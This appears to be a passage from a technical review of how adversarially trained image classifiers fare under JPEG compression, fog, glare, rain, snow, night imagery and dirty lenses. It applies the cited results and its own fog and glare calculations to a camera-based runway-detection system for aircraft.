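Compression also lowers accuracy on larger images. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that JPEG at quality 25 reduced a standard ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%. They did not test whether adversarial training reduces that loss. Adversarial training's average gain on ImageNet-100 was small, so the CIFAR-10 figures for JPEG are probably too optimistic for a cockpit camera.

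### Noise followed by compression

The public ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so a network tested on them sees each corruption with a layer of compression on top. Ford and colleagues measured the effect by also applying the corruptions in memory, without saving the images. They used an Inception v3 classifier, with standard training and with Gaussian augmentation up to σ = 0.4. They had no suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network to include. Accuracies are in percent:

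| Corruption | Standard, in memory | Gaussian, in memory | Standard, JPEG files | Gaussian, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 33.1 |

Compression lowered both networks' accuracy on the benchmark, but it hurt the noise-trained network much more. That network's advantage on shot noise shrank from 28.8 points to 4.5. Its accuracy on the most severe Gaussian noise fell from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly tell the compressed and uncompressed images apart. Noise training had prepared the network for independent changes at each pixel, and compression slightly altered those changes. On images corrupted in memory, without this extra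 compression, Gaussian augmentation also raised accuracy on JPEG compression from 56.2% to 63.6% and on pixelation from 42.8% to 51.8%. It therefore helped with noise and compression separately, but much less with noisy images that were then compressed.

### Ordinary and adversarial JPEG artefacts

An ordinary encoder rounds every coefficient by a fixed rule, regardless of what the network will make of the result. An attacker can change the same coefficients on purpose. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, built such an attack by limiting the perturbation in the transformed space instead of in pixels:

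‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

JPEG(x) stands for the coefficients of image x. PGD searches for the most harmful coefficients within the limit, and the attack converts them back into an image x′. This image contains JPEG-like patterns but is an adversarial example, not a corruption.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 against this and four other attacks. Over the useful range of perturbation limits, L2 training protected better than L∞ training against the JPEG attack and slightly worse against L∞ attacks. Protection did not always transfer between attack types. Training against strong elastic distortions, which warp the image, lowered accuracy against every other type.

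*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a second paper by the same group, shows that robustness to ordinary corruptions helps little against the optimised version. It scores a network's accuracy under an attack relative to networks trained against that attack, whose score is set at 100. On the JPEG attack, a standard ResNet-50 scored 1.8, as did one trained with AugMix, although AugMix is among the best methods for ordinary corruptions.

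L2 adversarial training did much better. It raised the average score over six attacks not used in training from 14.0 to 50.7, with a training budget of about 9.4 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. That budget is 47 times the largest L2 budget that Kireev and colleagues tried for ordinary corruptions on the same 100 categories, and training with it cut clean accuracy from 86.7% to 76.8%. A developer therefore can't expect one budget to suit both kinds of artefact.

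The order of compression and attack also matters. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, Evans and colleagues found that compressing an already attacked image raised a standard ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, while attacking an already compressed image lowered it to 8.5%. A PGD attack also reduced the accuracy of six adversarially trained networks by 4.5 to 8.2 points more when compression came first. Compression alone also reduces accuracy, so it may account for part of that drop.

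### Cameras, vibration and video links on aircraft

None of these experiments used aircraft images, so applying their results to flight is an inference. The inference is strongest for sensor noise, where the geometric argument and the CIFAR-10-C results agree. But a real camera usually filters and compresses its output before it reaches the network, so the noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. The ImageNet-C files suggest that this could cancel much of the benefit of training on simple Gaussian noise. It would be safer to train with noise recorded at the point where the network receives the image, or with simulated noise passed through the aircraft's own processing and compression.

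Engine and airframe vibration most resembles motion blur, and the evidence that adversarial training helps with motion blur is weaker. The gain is about three points at the best perturbation budget and roughly zero at the budgets used for security. Benchmark motion blur smears an image along a line, while vibration can shake the camera back and forth during one exposure. Blur also makes the position of a runway edge uncertain.

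Video compression uses block transforms and rounding, as JPEG does, so some of the JPEG gain may carry over to a video link. But video encoders also predict each frame from others, so a lost packet can leave errors that persist or move through several frames. Still-image JPEG tests don't include these errors. Compression may also remove some of an attacker's perturbation if it was added before transmission. It won't remove a perturbation added by an attacker who can alter the decoded frames, and it may already have weakened the network.

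## Fog, haze, glare and low contrast

Fog changes large areas of an image by similar amounts and reduces the contrast between them, whereas noise and compression mostly alter fine detail. Fog is also the clearest case of adversarial training doing harm. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images at every perturbation budget they tried.

### What fog does to a runway image

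The standard model of fog and haze treats each pixel as a mixture of light from the object and light from the fog:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance d, and β depends on the fog's density.

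β can be estimated from visibility, which is commonly defined as the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the horizon falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 1,500 m, β is 0.002 per metre, and t for a runway 1,000 m away is exp(−2), or about 0.135.

Suppose the runway markings have a brightness of 0.8, the asphalt 0.2 and the fog 0.9. The camera then records:

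- Markings: 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.865 = 0.886
- Asphalt: 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.865 = 0.805

The contrast between them shrinks from 153 brightness steps (out of 255) to 21. The asphalt becomes 154 steps brighter, about 19 times an L∞ budget of 8/255. The same calculation for other points on the approach gives:

| Distance to runway | Transmission t | Marking contrast, in steps | Change in asphalt, in steps |
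|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 0.002 | 0.4 | 178 |
| 2,000 m | 0.018 | 3 | 175 |
| 1,000 m | 0.135 | 21 | 154 |
| 500 m | 0.37 | 56 | 113 |
| 280 m | 0.57 | 87 | 77 |

At 3,000 m the contrast is less than one brightness step, so an ordinary 8-bit image doesn't contain the markings and no training method can recover them. Training can only matter closer in, where the markings are faint but present. (The figures assume uniform fog and pixel values proportional to light, which most cameras' processing changes somewhat.)

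Fog therefore multiplies the contrast by t and adds a veil of light, A(1 − t). Two of the benchmark corruptions nearly separate these effects. The contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the image's average, and the brightness corruption brightens the whole image while mostly preserving the differences within it.

### Accuracy in fog, low contrast and bright light

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared several ways of training a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. AutoAugment, in the last row, is a learned mixture of image transformations, from which they removed the brightness and contrast operations. Accuracies are in percent:

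| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 94.9 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 93.7 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 92.4 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 87.1 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 96.4 |

The adversarially trained network is 9 points worse than the standard one on clean images, so some of the gap in each column is unrelated to weather. The gap is much larger in fog, at 17 points, but in bright images it is 8 points, about the same as on clean images.

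The 5-point contrast loss depends heavily on which standard network is used for comparison. Ford and colleagues report the same 77.0% average for their adversarially trained network, which is probably the same network, but their standard network averages 92.2%, which makes the loss 15 points. At the highest severity, the standard network scores 85.7% and the adversarially trained network scores 55.3%. In the mildest fog, the gap is only 8 points, about the same as on clean images, so the extra harm comes from denser fog.

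Kireev and colleagues avoid this problem because they used the same training set-up for all their networks and compared different budgets. Accuracy on the contrast corruption fell from 76.4% with standard training to 72.3% at an L2 budget of 0.01, 50.5% at 0.5 and 44.0% at 1. Accuracy on the brightness corruption barely changed at small budgets and was still 79.0% at a budget of 1.

Adversarial training seems to do much more harm when contrast is lost than when light is added. The size of the change in L2 distance doesn't explain this difference, because brightness changes are about as large as fog by that measure. Kireev and colleagues also measured LPIPS, a perceptual distance, in which fog scores 0.33 at the highest severity, contrast 0.39 and brightness only 0.13.

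The harm is larger still on photographs at ImageNet resolution. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested networks on images with reduced contrast, sorted into 16 broad categories. They compared standard networks with versions trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255:

| Network | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.9 | 23.6 |
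| ResNet-50 | 83.6 | 29.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 82.4 | 33.1 |
| XCiT-S12 (a transformer) | 98.9 | 47.6 |

People scored 66.1% on the same images, so adversarial training took three of these networks from well above human accuracy to well below it, while ResNet-18 started only slightly above. On colour and greyscale images in the same 16 categories, ResNet-50 fell only from 97.2% to 91.3%, so a general loss of accuracy explains little of the drop. L2 training did about as badly as L∞ training, with ResNet-50 scoring 32.1%. Larger networks didn't help much either. An adversarially trained transformer with four times as many parameters as XCiT-S12 scored 47.4%.

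This is probably the most worrying result so far for a cockpit camera, because the images are closer to the right size, the perturbation budget is a common choice for security, and the standard networks started out very good at the task.

### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues studied why the same training method helps with noise but hurts in fog. Their explanation uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form its broad light and dark areas, while high-frequency waves vary from pixel to pixel and form its fine texture.

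Their main tool, the Fourier heat map, shows how sensitive a network is to each wave. They make it like this:

1. Take a single wave pattern and scale it to a fixed L2 length.
2. Add it to a test image with a random sign, separately in each colour channel.
3. Repeat this for many test images and record the network's error rate.
4. Do the same for every other wave and plot the error rates on a grid, with the slowest waves in the middle and the finest at the edges.

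The CIFAR-10 test added waves with an L2 length of 4, eight times the usual limit in security research, to 1,000 test images. The standard network made many errors everywhere on the map except in a small area at the centre, where the slowest waves are. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both made the network much less sensitive to fine waves. But they also shrank the safe area at the centre, so both networks handled the slowest waves worse than the standard one did.

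Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which they added random noise of length 8, restricted to a narrow band of frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better when it contained high frequencies.

Fog and contrast changes consist mostly of slow waves. The fog equation shows why. If t is the same across the image, the change that fog makes is

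I − J = (1 − t)(A − J)

This change is a constant minus a faint copy of the image. Natural images have most of their energy at low spatial frequencies, so the change does too.

Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on gradual variation across the image. This would make the network more robust to noise, which corrupts fine detail, but less robust to fog, which alters the gradual variation.

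Filters provide some of the best evidence for this. When Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, in front of a CIFAR-10 network, its fog accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% and its contrast accuracy from 82.3% to 69.2%. No attack was involved, so losing fine detail alone can cause some of the harm. On ImageNet, a low-pass filter lowered fog accuracy from 57.2% to 40.3%. A very mild high-pass filter, which removes some of the slowest variation, raised fog accuracy to 64.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about one point.

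The ImageNet experiments didn't include an adversarially trained network, but they did include one trained on Gaussian noise, which had a fog accuracy of 47.4%. Tests on stored benchmark images can understate how much fog accuracy is lost through noise training. In Ford and colleagues' tests, noise training lowered fog accuracy by 5.9 points on uncompressed ImageNet-C images but by only 0.1 points on the published JPEG files.

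Other researchers have confirmed that adversarially trained networks make little use of fine detail. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) removed the higher half of the frequency range, in each direction, from CIFAR-10 images. A standard ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 46.7%, while an adversarially trained one's fell from 82.0% to 78.6%. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui) also found less high-frequency content in the internal layers of an adversarially trained network.

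### Does frequency explain the harm?

Yin and colleagues found that training a network on noise modeled on fog made it less accurate in fog. This tested whether training on slow variation would help, as it should if fog hurts by adding slow variation. They measured how strongly fog changes each wave, generated random noise with the same strengths, and added this "fog noise" to the training images. The heat map showed that the network became more robust to slow waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe.

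They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but needs slow variation, because much of an image's information is there. The fog equation suggests another reason. Real fog removes part of the picture's own contrast, while random noise adds an unrelated pattern and leaves that contrast in place, so a network trained on fog noise gets no practice with faint objects.

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, tested the frequency explanation more directly. They looked at the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows the parts of an image to which the network is sensitive. They then added a term to the training loss that pushes this gradient towards either slow or fine variation. Their adversarially trained networks used a budget of 8/255 and either PGD or the single-step fast gradient sign method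 (FGSM). Accuracies on CIFAR-10-C are in percent:

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 91.6 | 48.7 |
| Standard, pushed to low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 91.5 | 54.3 |
| FGSM | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| FGSM, pushed to high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 81.0 | 62.9 |
| FGSM, pushed to low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
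| PGD | 79.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

Pushing the FGSM network towards high frequencies raised its accuracy in fog and low contrast and lowered it in noise, as the explanation predicts. The contrast gain is better evidence than the fog gain, which is only about as large as the variation between training runs. The push recovered less than a fifth of the 23 points lost in fog through FGSM training, even though it shifted the gradient strongly towards fine variation. It also lowered accuracy under brightness changes, although brightness, like fog and contrast, is a slow change.

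Shifting the standard network moderately towards low frequencies improved its performance on noisy images by almost 6 points without reducing it in fog. Chan and colleagues suspect that adversarial training goes too far and makes networks concentrate on the very lowest frequencies.

The FGSM network also classified almost none of the PGD-attacked images correctly, so it lost accuracy in fog without gaining real protection against attacks.

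Reliance on low frequencies apparently isn't what makes these networks hard to attack. Huang and colleagues trained a network only on images without fine detail, and PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0.05%, compared with 51.7% for the adversarially trained network. They also object that Yin and colleagues' account can't explain why adversarial training works on datasets where the attacks are mostly low-frequency.

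Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex resist attacks better and rely more on low frequencies. But when they pushed ordinary networks towards low frequencies directly, and much further, resistance to attacks improved only modestly. They similarly conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product. If the same is true of adversarial training, it may be possible to build a network that resists attacks without losing so much accuracy in fog, but none of these experiments produced one.

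Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, are the most sceptical. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, and found no meaningful relationship between low-frequency bias and accuracy on corrupted images. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, a stronger low-frequency bias was associated with lower accuracy. But those networks differed only in the attack used for training, so the study can't separate the effect of the bias from that of the attack budget. It also averages over many corruptions, which would hide opposite effects in noise and fog. The results are therefore good evidence against treating frequency bias as a general theory of robustness, but weaker evidence against its role in fog.

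Low contrast can distort the measurement of frequency bias. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) reduced photographs to 20% contrast, added noise in one frequency band at a time and recorded how much noise it took to bring accuracy down to 50%. It concluded that adversarial training makes networks sensitive to a wider range of frequencies, which would not fit the idea that it simply makes them ignore fine detail. But adversarially trained networks do badly at 20% contrast before any noise is added, so noise in almost any band can push their accuracy below 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this and made other changes to the test, and found that adversarially trained networks clustered among those sensitive to the narrowest ranges of frequencies.

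*FastDINOv2* (2025) reports that a training schedule based on low-frequency images improved accuracy in fog and frost and under changes in brightness and contrast, and attributes the improvement to greater reliance on fine detail. However, it infers that reliance from the corruption scores themselves, so the result doesn't independently confirm that explanation.

Frequency reliance is probably part of the cause, but I = J·t + A(1 − t) also points to a simpler one. Fog with a uniform t weakens fine and coarse patterns by the same factor, so the network must respond to faint differences, and adversarial training makes it less responsive to small ones. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken the markings by 8 steps and brighten the asphalt by 8. This would remove 16 of the 21 steps of contrast left at 1,000 m and could erase the markings completely at 2,000 m. A network trained to ignore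 changes of that size may well fail to detect the runway too.

This would explain why contrast loss does so much more damage than added brightness. It can't be the full explanation, because accuracy on low-contrast images already drops by 4 points at an L2 budget of 0.01, which is far too small to hide an object. Nobody in this literature has tested the explanation directly. A test could vary both the contrast of runway markings and the training budget, and check whether detection fails when the contrast approaches twice the budget.

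### Glare

A literature search found no study that tests adversarially trained networks on real glare, so what follows is extrapolation from the brightness and contrast results.

Glare occurs when light from a low sun or a bright reflection scatters in the windscreen and lens. It adds a veil of light V to the image, and any pixel that exceeds the camera's maximum becomes pure white:

I = min(1, g(J + V))

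Here g is the exposure, with 1 as the normal setting. With V = 0.3, the markings from the fog example go from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 and the asphalt goes from 0.2 to 0.5, which still leaves 128 steps of contrast. With V = 0.8, both are pure white and the markings disappear. If the camera then halves its exposure, the markings come out at 0.8 and the asphalt at 0.5. This restores 77 steps of contrast, half of what there was in clear conditions.

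A mild veil is similar to the brightness corruption, so adversarial training with a small perturbation budget would probably do little harm. Glare with reduced exposure is closer to the contrast corruption, where adversarial training did a lot of harm. Saturated areas have lost their information, so the choice of training method makes no difference there.

Both benchmark corruptions change the whole image evenly, but real glare is strongest near its source. It can also create streaks and ghost images that a network might mistake for runway lights or markings. Automatic exposure responds to the whole frame, so a low sun in one corner can make the runway darker in the image even where the glare barely reaches it. A glare test for a landing system should use the actual camera with its exposure control running, because adding brightness to stored images would not reproduce the loss of contrast.

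## Rain, snow, night imagery and dirty lenses

Fog and glare make a runway harder to see across large parts of the image. Rain, snow and dirt can hide parts of the runway completely, and darkness removes most of the light the camera needs. Snow on the ground also changes the scene itself, so even a perfect camera would produce images unlike the summer ones used in training.

### What each condition does to the image

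Falling raindrops blur into streaks during the exposure, and each streak hides a small part of the scene for one frame. Drops on the windscreen or lens stay longer and bend light onto the wrong pixels. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a driving dataset with simulated lens damage, describes the effect as scattering, smearing and blur, which reduce sharpness and local contrast but preserve the overall layout of the scene. Falling snow also hides small areas briefly, while settled snow hides markings and turns the grass white.

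At night, the camera collects few photons, and their random arrival produces noise. A pixel that collects N photons has noise of about √N, so the signal is 100 times the noise at 10,000 photons but only five times the noise at 25. The asphalt may not be visible at all, in which case the network has to find the runway from its lights, which are small bright points on black and look nothing like painted markings in daylight.

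*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) divides lens soiling into opaque (mud, dust, snow) and translucent (water). Both types usually stay in the same place from frame to frame, and mud can block the camera completely. But *SoilingNet* (2019) notes that other parts of the image may stay clean enough to use. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports that dust on the sensor itself appears as small, mostly circular shadows.

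A simple formula covers most of these cases:

I = (1 − m)J + mD

J is the clean pixel, D is the brightness of the dirt, drop or snowflake, and m is its opacity at that pixel, from 0 to 1. Where m is 1, the obstruction completely hides the scene and no training method can recover it, so the network has to use the remaining pixels.

Suppose mud covers a patch of 20 × 20 pixels and changes every value there by half the brightness range. The patch is 0.04% of a 1,024 × 1,024 image, but the change has an L2 norm of about 17, and each value moves by about 128/255, which is 16 times an L∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training with that budget therefore does not directly protect against the mud, and any benefit must come from what else the network learns during training.

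### The snow, frost and brightness corruptions

The modest gains that L2 training brought on snow and frost came from CIFAR-10-C's small images. Results on larger photographs are worse. Rusak and colleagues report these ImageNet-C accuracies, in percent:

| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
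| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 15 points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for most of its loss on brightness and could account for its losses on snow and frost. The ResNet-152 gained 3.3 points on snow, but it also had an extra denoising layer, so the gain may not come from adversarial training.

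Rusak and colleagues had more success training the classifier against random noise from a small network, which was trained to make the noise as harmful as possible. ResNet-50's snow accuracy rose from 33% to 36% when the noise was independent at each pixel, and to 39%, with no loss of clean accuracy, when neighbouring pixels could vary together in patches of up to 3 × 3. They attribute the extra gain to the noise looking more like snow. So training against worst-case perturbations can help with snow if the perturbations roughly resemble it.

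Spatter, the extra corruption that simulates water or mud on the lens, would be the most relevant here. Kireev and colleagues note that researchers don't commonly use it, and a literature search found no separate spatter score for an adversarially trained classifier.

### Simulated rain and snow on traffic signs

The closest thing to a direct test on rain uses *CURE-TSR* (2017), a dataset of traffic signs cropped from real and simulated street scenes. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) explains that the dataset's creators added the weather with visual-effects software and set the five severity levels by eye. At level 5, small and distant signs are nearly invisible.

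Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a small network on these signs, using clean images and images attacked at an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the heaviest rain it scored 54.0%, against 57.9% for a network with standard training (averages of five runs). In the heaviest snow, both networks scored below 70%. Both had calibration errors above 30% in both conditions, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

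AugMix, which easily beat adversarial training on the standard corruption benchmarks, scored only 29.7% in the heaviest rain. This version left out the consistency term, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a low score. Rain streaks are apparently quite different from anything AugMix's image operations produce. A high average on the 15 benchmark corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well in rain.

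*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports an earlier comparison on the same dataset, with data augmentation for both the standard and the PGD-trained network. Each cell shows accuracy in percent at severity levels 3, 4 and 5:

| Condition | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 72.7, 71.7, 66.9 | 68.9, 66.4, 60.5 |
| Snow | 86.5, 74.8, 60.9 | 82.9, 77.3, 61.8 |
| Loss of colour | 87.9, 85.1, 78.8 | 84.7, 75.2, 64.9 |
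| Haze | 55.2, 54.0, 47.5 | 83.8, 63.1, 53.4 |

The two studies agree that adversarial training makes heavy rain worse, by four to six points. For snow the effect is mixed and small.

The haze result conflicts with the evidence that adversarial training hurts performance in fog. The gain of nearly 29 points at level 3 deserves some weight, but the standard network's 55.2% looks oddly low given that the same kind of network scored 86.5% in level 3 snow, and most of the gain disappears by level 4. The fog losses are probably more reliable evidence because they appear across several datasets and many networks. Still, the harm evidently depends on the kind of haze and on the rest of the training.

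All of these results come from very small images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues resized the signs to 32 × 32 pixels and used a network with only two convolutional layers. A rain streak that crosses a whole sign at that size might cover only a small fraction of a runway.

### Night and dirty lenses

The search found no test of an adversarially trained classifier on real photographs taken in rain, at night or through a dirty lens. CURE-TSR includes simulated darkness and lens dirt, but the search found no adversarial-training results on either. *WoodScape* (2019) has 5,000 images annotated for real soiling, intended for networks that detect the dirt.

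*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) comes closest to real contamination, with five photographs in which real raindrops misled a traffic-sign network. The photographs came from a search for images that would fool the network, so they show that water on a lens can cause errors but not how often it does.

The best available estimate for night imagery combines results on noise and contrast. Low light adds noise, which adversarially trained models handle well, at least on small images, but it also reduces contrast, which they handle badly. For a dark runway with faint markings, the contrast losses are large enough that adversarial training seems more likely to hurt than help. Bright runway lights on a black background have plenty of contrast, so adversarial training could either help or hurt there.

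Night can also make other changes harder to handle. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested driving networks under several changed conditions at once and found that switching between day and night was the main factor that amplified the effects of the other changes. A network that handles daytime rain and dry nights may therefore still fail on a rainy night.

### Reliance on the background

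Weather can also cause errors without hiding the runway. A network trained mostly on summer approaches may learn that runways have green grass on both sides. The grass is a spurious cue, one that accompanies the right answer in the training images but doesn't define it. Snow and darkness can hide the grass. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training makes networks depend more on such cues.

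Their theory uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature of x by a weight in θ and adds up the results. For one example with correct value y, the worst attack within an Lp budget ε increases the size of the error to

|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm ‖θ‖q. Against an L2 attack, this norm is the L2 length of the weights, and against an L∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

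Suppose a core feature (the runway's shape) and a spurious one (the grass) match perfectly in training. A model can put a weight of 1 on the shape, or ½ on each:

- Against L2 attacks, sharing the weight reduces the norm from 1 to 0.71, so the attacker can do 29% less damage.
- Against L∞ attacks, the sum is 1 either way, and sharing gains nothing.
- If the grass feature has values three times as large, it needs a weight of only ⅙ instead of ½. The sum falls to 0.67, and L∞ training also favours using the grass.

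A second cue helps against an attacker, who must then defeat both cues, but it does harm when snow covers the grass.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, using five L2 and five L∞ budgets for each of two sizes. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto backgrounds from images of the same category or from random images, and measures reliance on background by the drop in accuracy between the two. The drop was larger than for standard networks in nine of the ten L2 networks, but in only five of the ten L∞ networks. ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the standard version lost 9.7%. On Waterbirds, which places land birds over water and water birds over land, all ten L2 networks and six of the L∞ networks had larger accuracy gaps than their standard counterparts.

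The reliance grew almost steadily with the L2 budget. A budget of 5 is 25 times the largest that Kireev and colleagues tried for corruptions on ImageNet-100, so a network tuned for corruptions may have little of this reliance.

Moayeri and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training hurts natural robustness only when a change breaks spurious cues. They base this on finding that accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed roughly proportional to clean accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, fell proportionally more. But an ImageNet-C average can hide large drops on individual corruptions. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, adversarial training cut ResNet-50's fog accuracy from 45.8% to 5.8%, even though that kind of fog doesn't change the relationship between object and background.

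Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour partly predicted the category. The stronger this link was in training, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted in the same way. A network that relies on the colour of the grass could therefore do well in an attack test on runway images if they come from the same season as the training images.

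### When perturbations reduce that reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. Their model has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees in a fraction ζ of training images. Each feature is Gaussian with mean +μ or −μ, so a larger μ makes the feature easier to read. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb the data, and fit a new classifier to the result. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

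L∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on the balanced test in two situations:

- The spurious link is only moderately strong.
- The link is very strong, but the core feature is easier to read than the spurious one.

When the link is strong and the spurious feature is easier to read, perturbations do harm. L2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit.

A small calculation with one number per feature, unit variance and an L∞ budget of 0.3 shows the pattern. The last two columns give accuracy on balanced data, in percent, for the best linear classifier in each case:

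| Core μ₁ | Spurious μ₂ | Agreement ζ | Trained on clean data | Trained on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 63.0 | 53.6 |

The attack subtracts 0.3 from the average signal of both features. The core feature's average signal is μ₁, and the spurious feature's is (2ζ − 1)μ₂ because it points the wrong way in some images. In the first row, the attack reduces the core signal from 1 to 0.7 and the spurious signal from 0.6 to 0.3. The spurious feature loses proportionally more, so the new classifier relies on it less. In the last row, the core signal also falls to 0.7, but the spurious signal falls from 1.8 to 1.5. The spurious feature loses proportionally less, so the classifier relies on it much more.

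The possible harm in this example is far larger than the possible gain. Wang and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data and say that it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to read in real images. For runways, the dangerous case seems quite plausible. A distant runway covers few pixels, while the fields around it fill the frame, and if nearly all the training images come from summer days, the runway and those fields almost always appear together. Nobody has tested whether adversarially trained runway networks rely more on the surroundings. An easy test would be to paste runways onto snowy and dark backgrounds, much as ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto different backgrounds.

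### Do synthetic corruptions predict real weather?

Nearly all the evidence above uses artificial weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked how well such tests match real conditions. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear street scenes, and measured each one on the 15 benchmark corruptions at severity 3. They then tested the same networks on ACDC, which contains real driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The correlations across networks were:

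| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The comparison omits rain because none of the 15 corruptions imitates it. Networks' scores on synthetic snow explain about 75% of the variation in their scores on real snow (the squared correlation). Synthetic fog explains 12% of the variation in real fog, and the brightness corruption explains 7% at night. Synthetic frost predicts scores in real fog better than synthetic fog does, perhaps because a translucent layer of ice resembles haze.

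Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to collect real-world images to compare networks. That goes too far for a landing system, which has to work in fog and at night, where the correlation is weakest. A correlation also doesn't show how often networks fail. Two networks could rank in the same order in synthetic and real snow while both fail far more often in real snow.

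The overall correlation may also partly reflect the fact that better networks do better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is network f's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one, and β is the accuracy expected on the changed set from a standard network with the same acc₁. In a study of 204 ImageNet models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to norm-bounded attacks. ImageNetV2 contains no deliberate bad weather, so these figures don't contradict the strong result for snow, but they are a reason to distrust averages.

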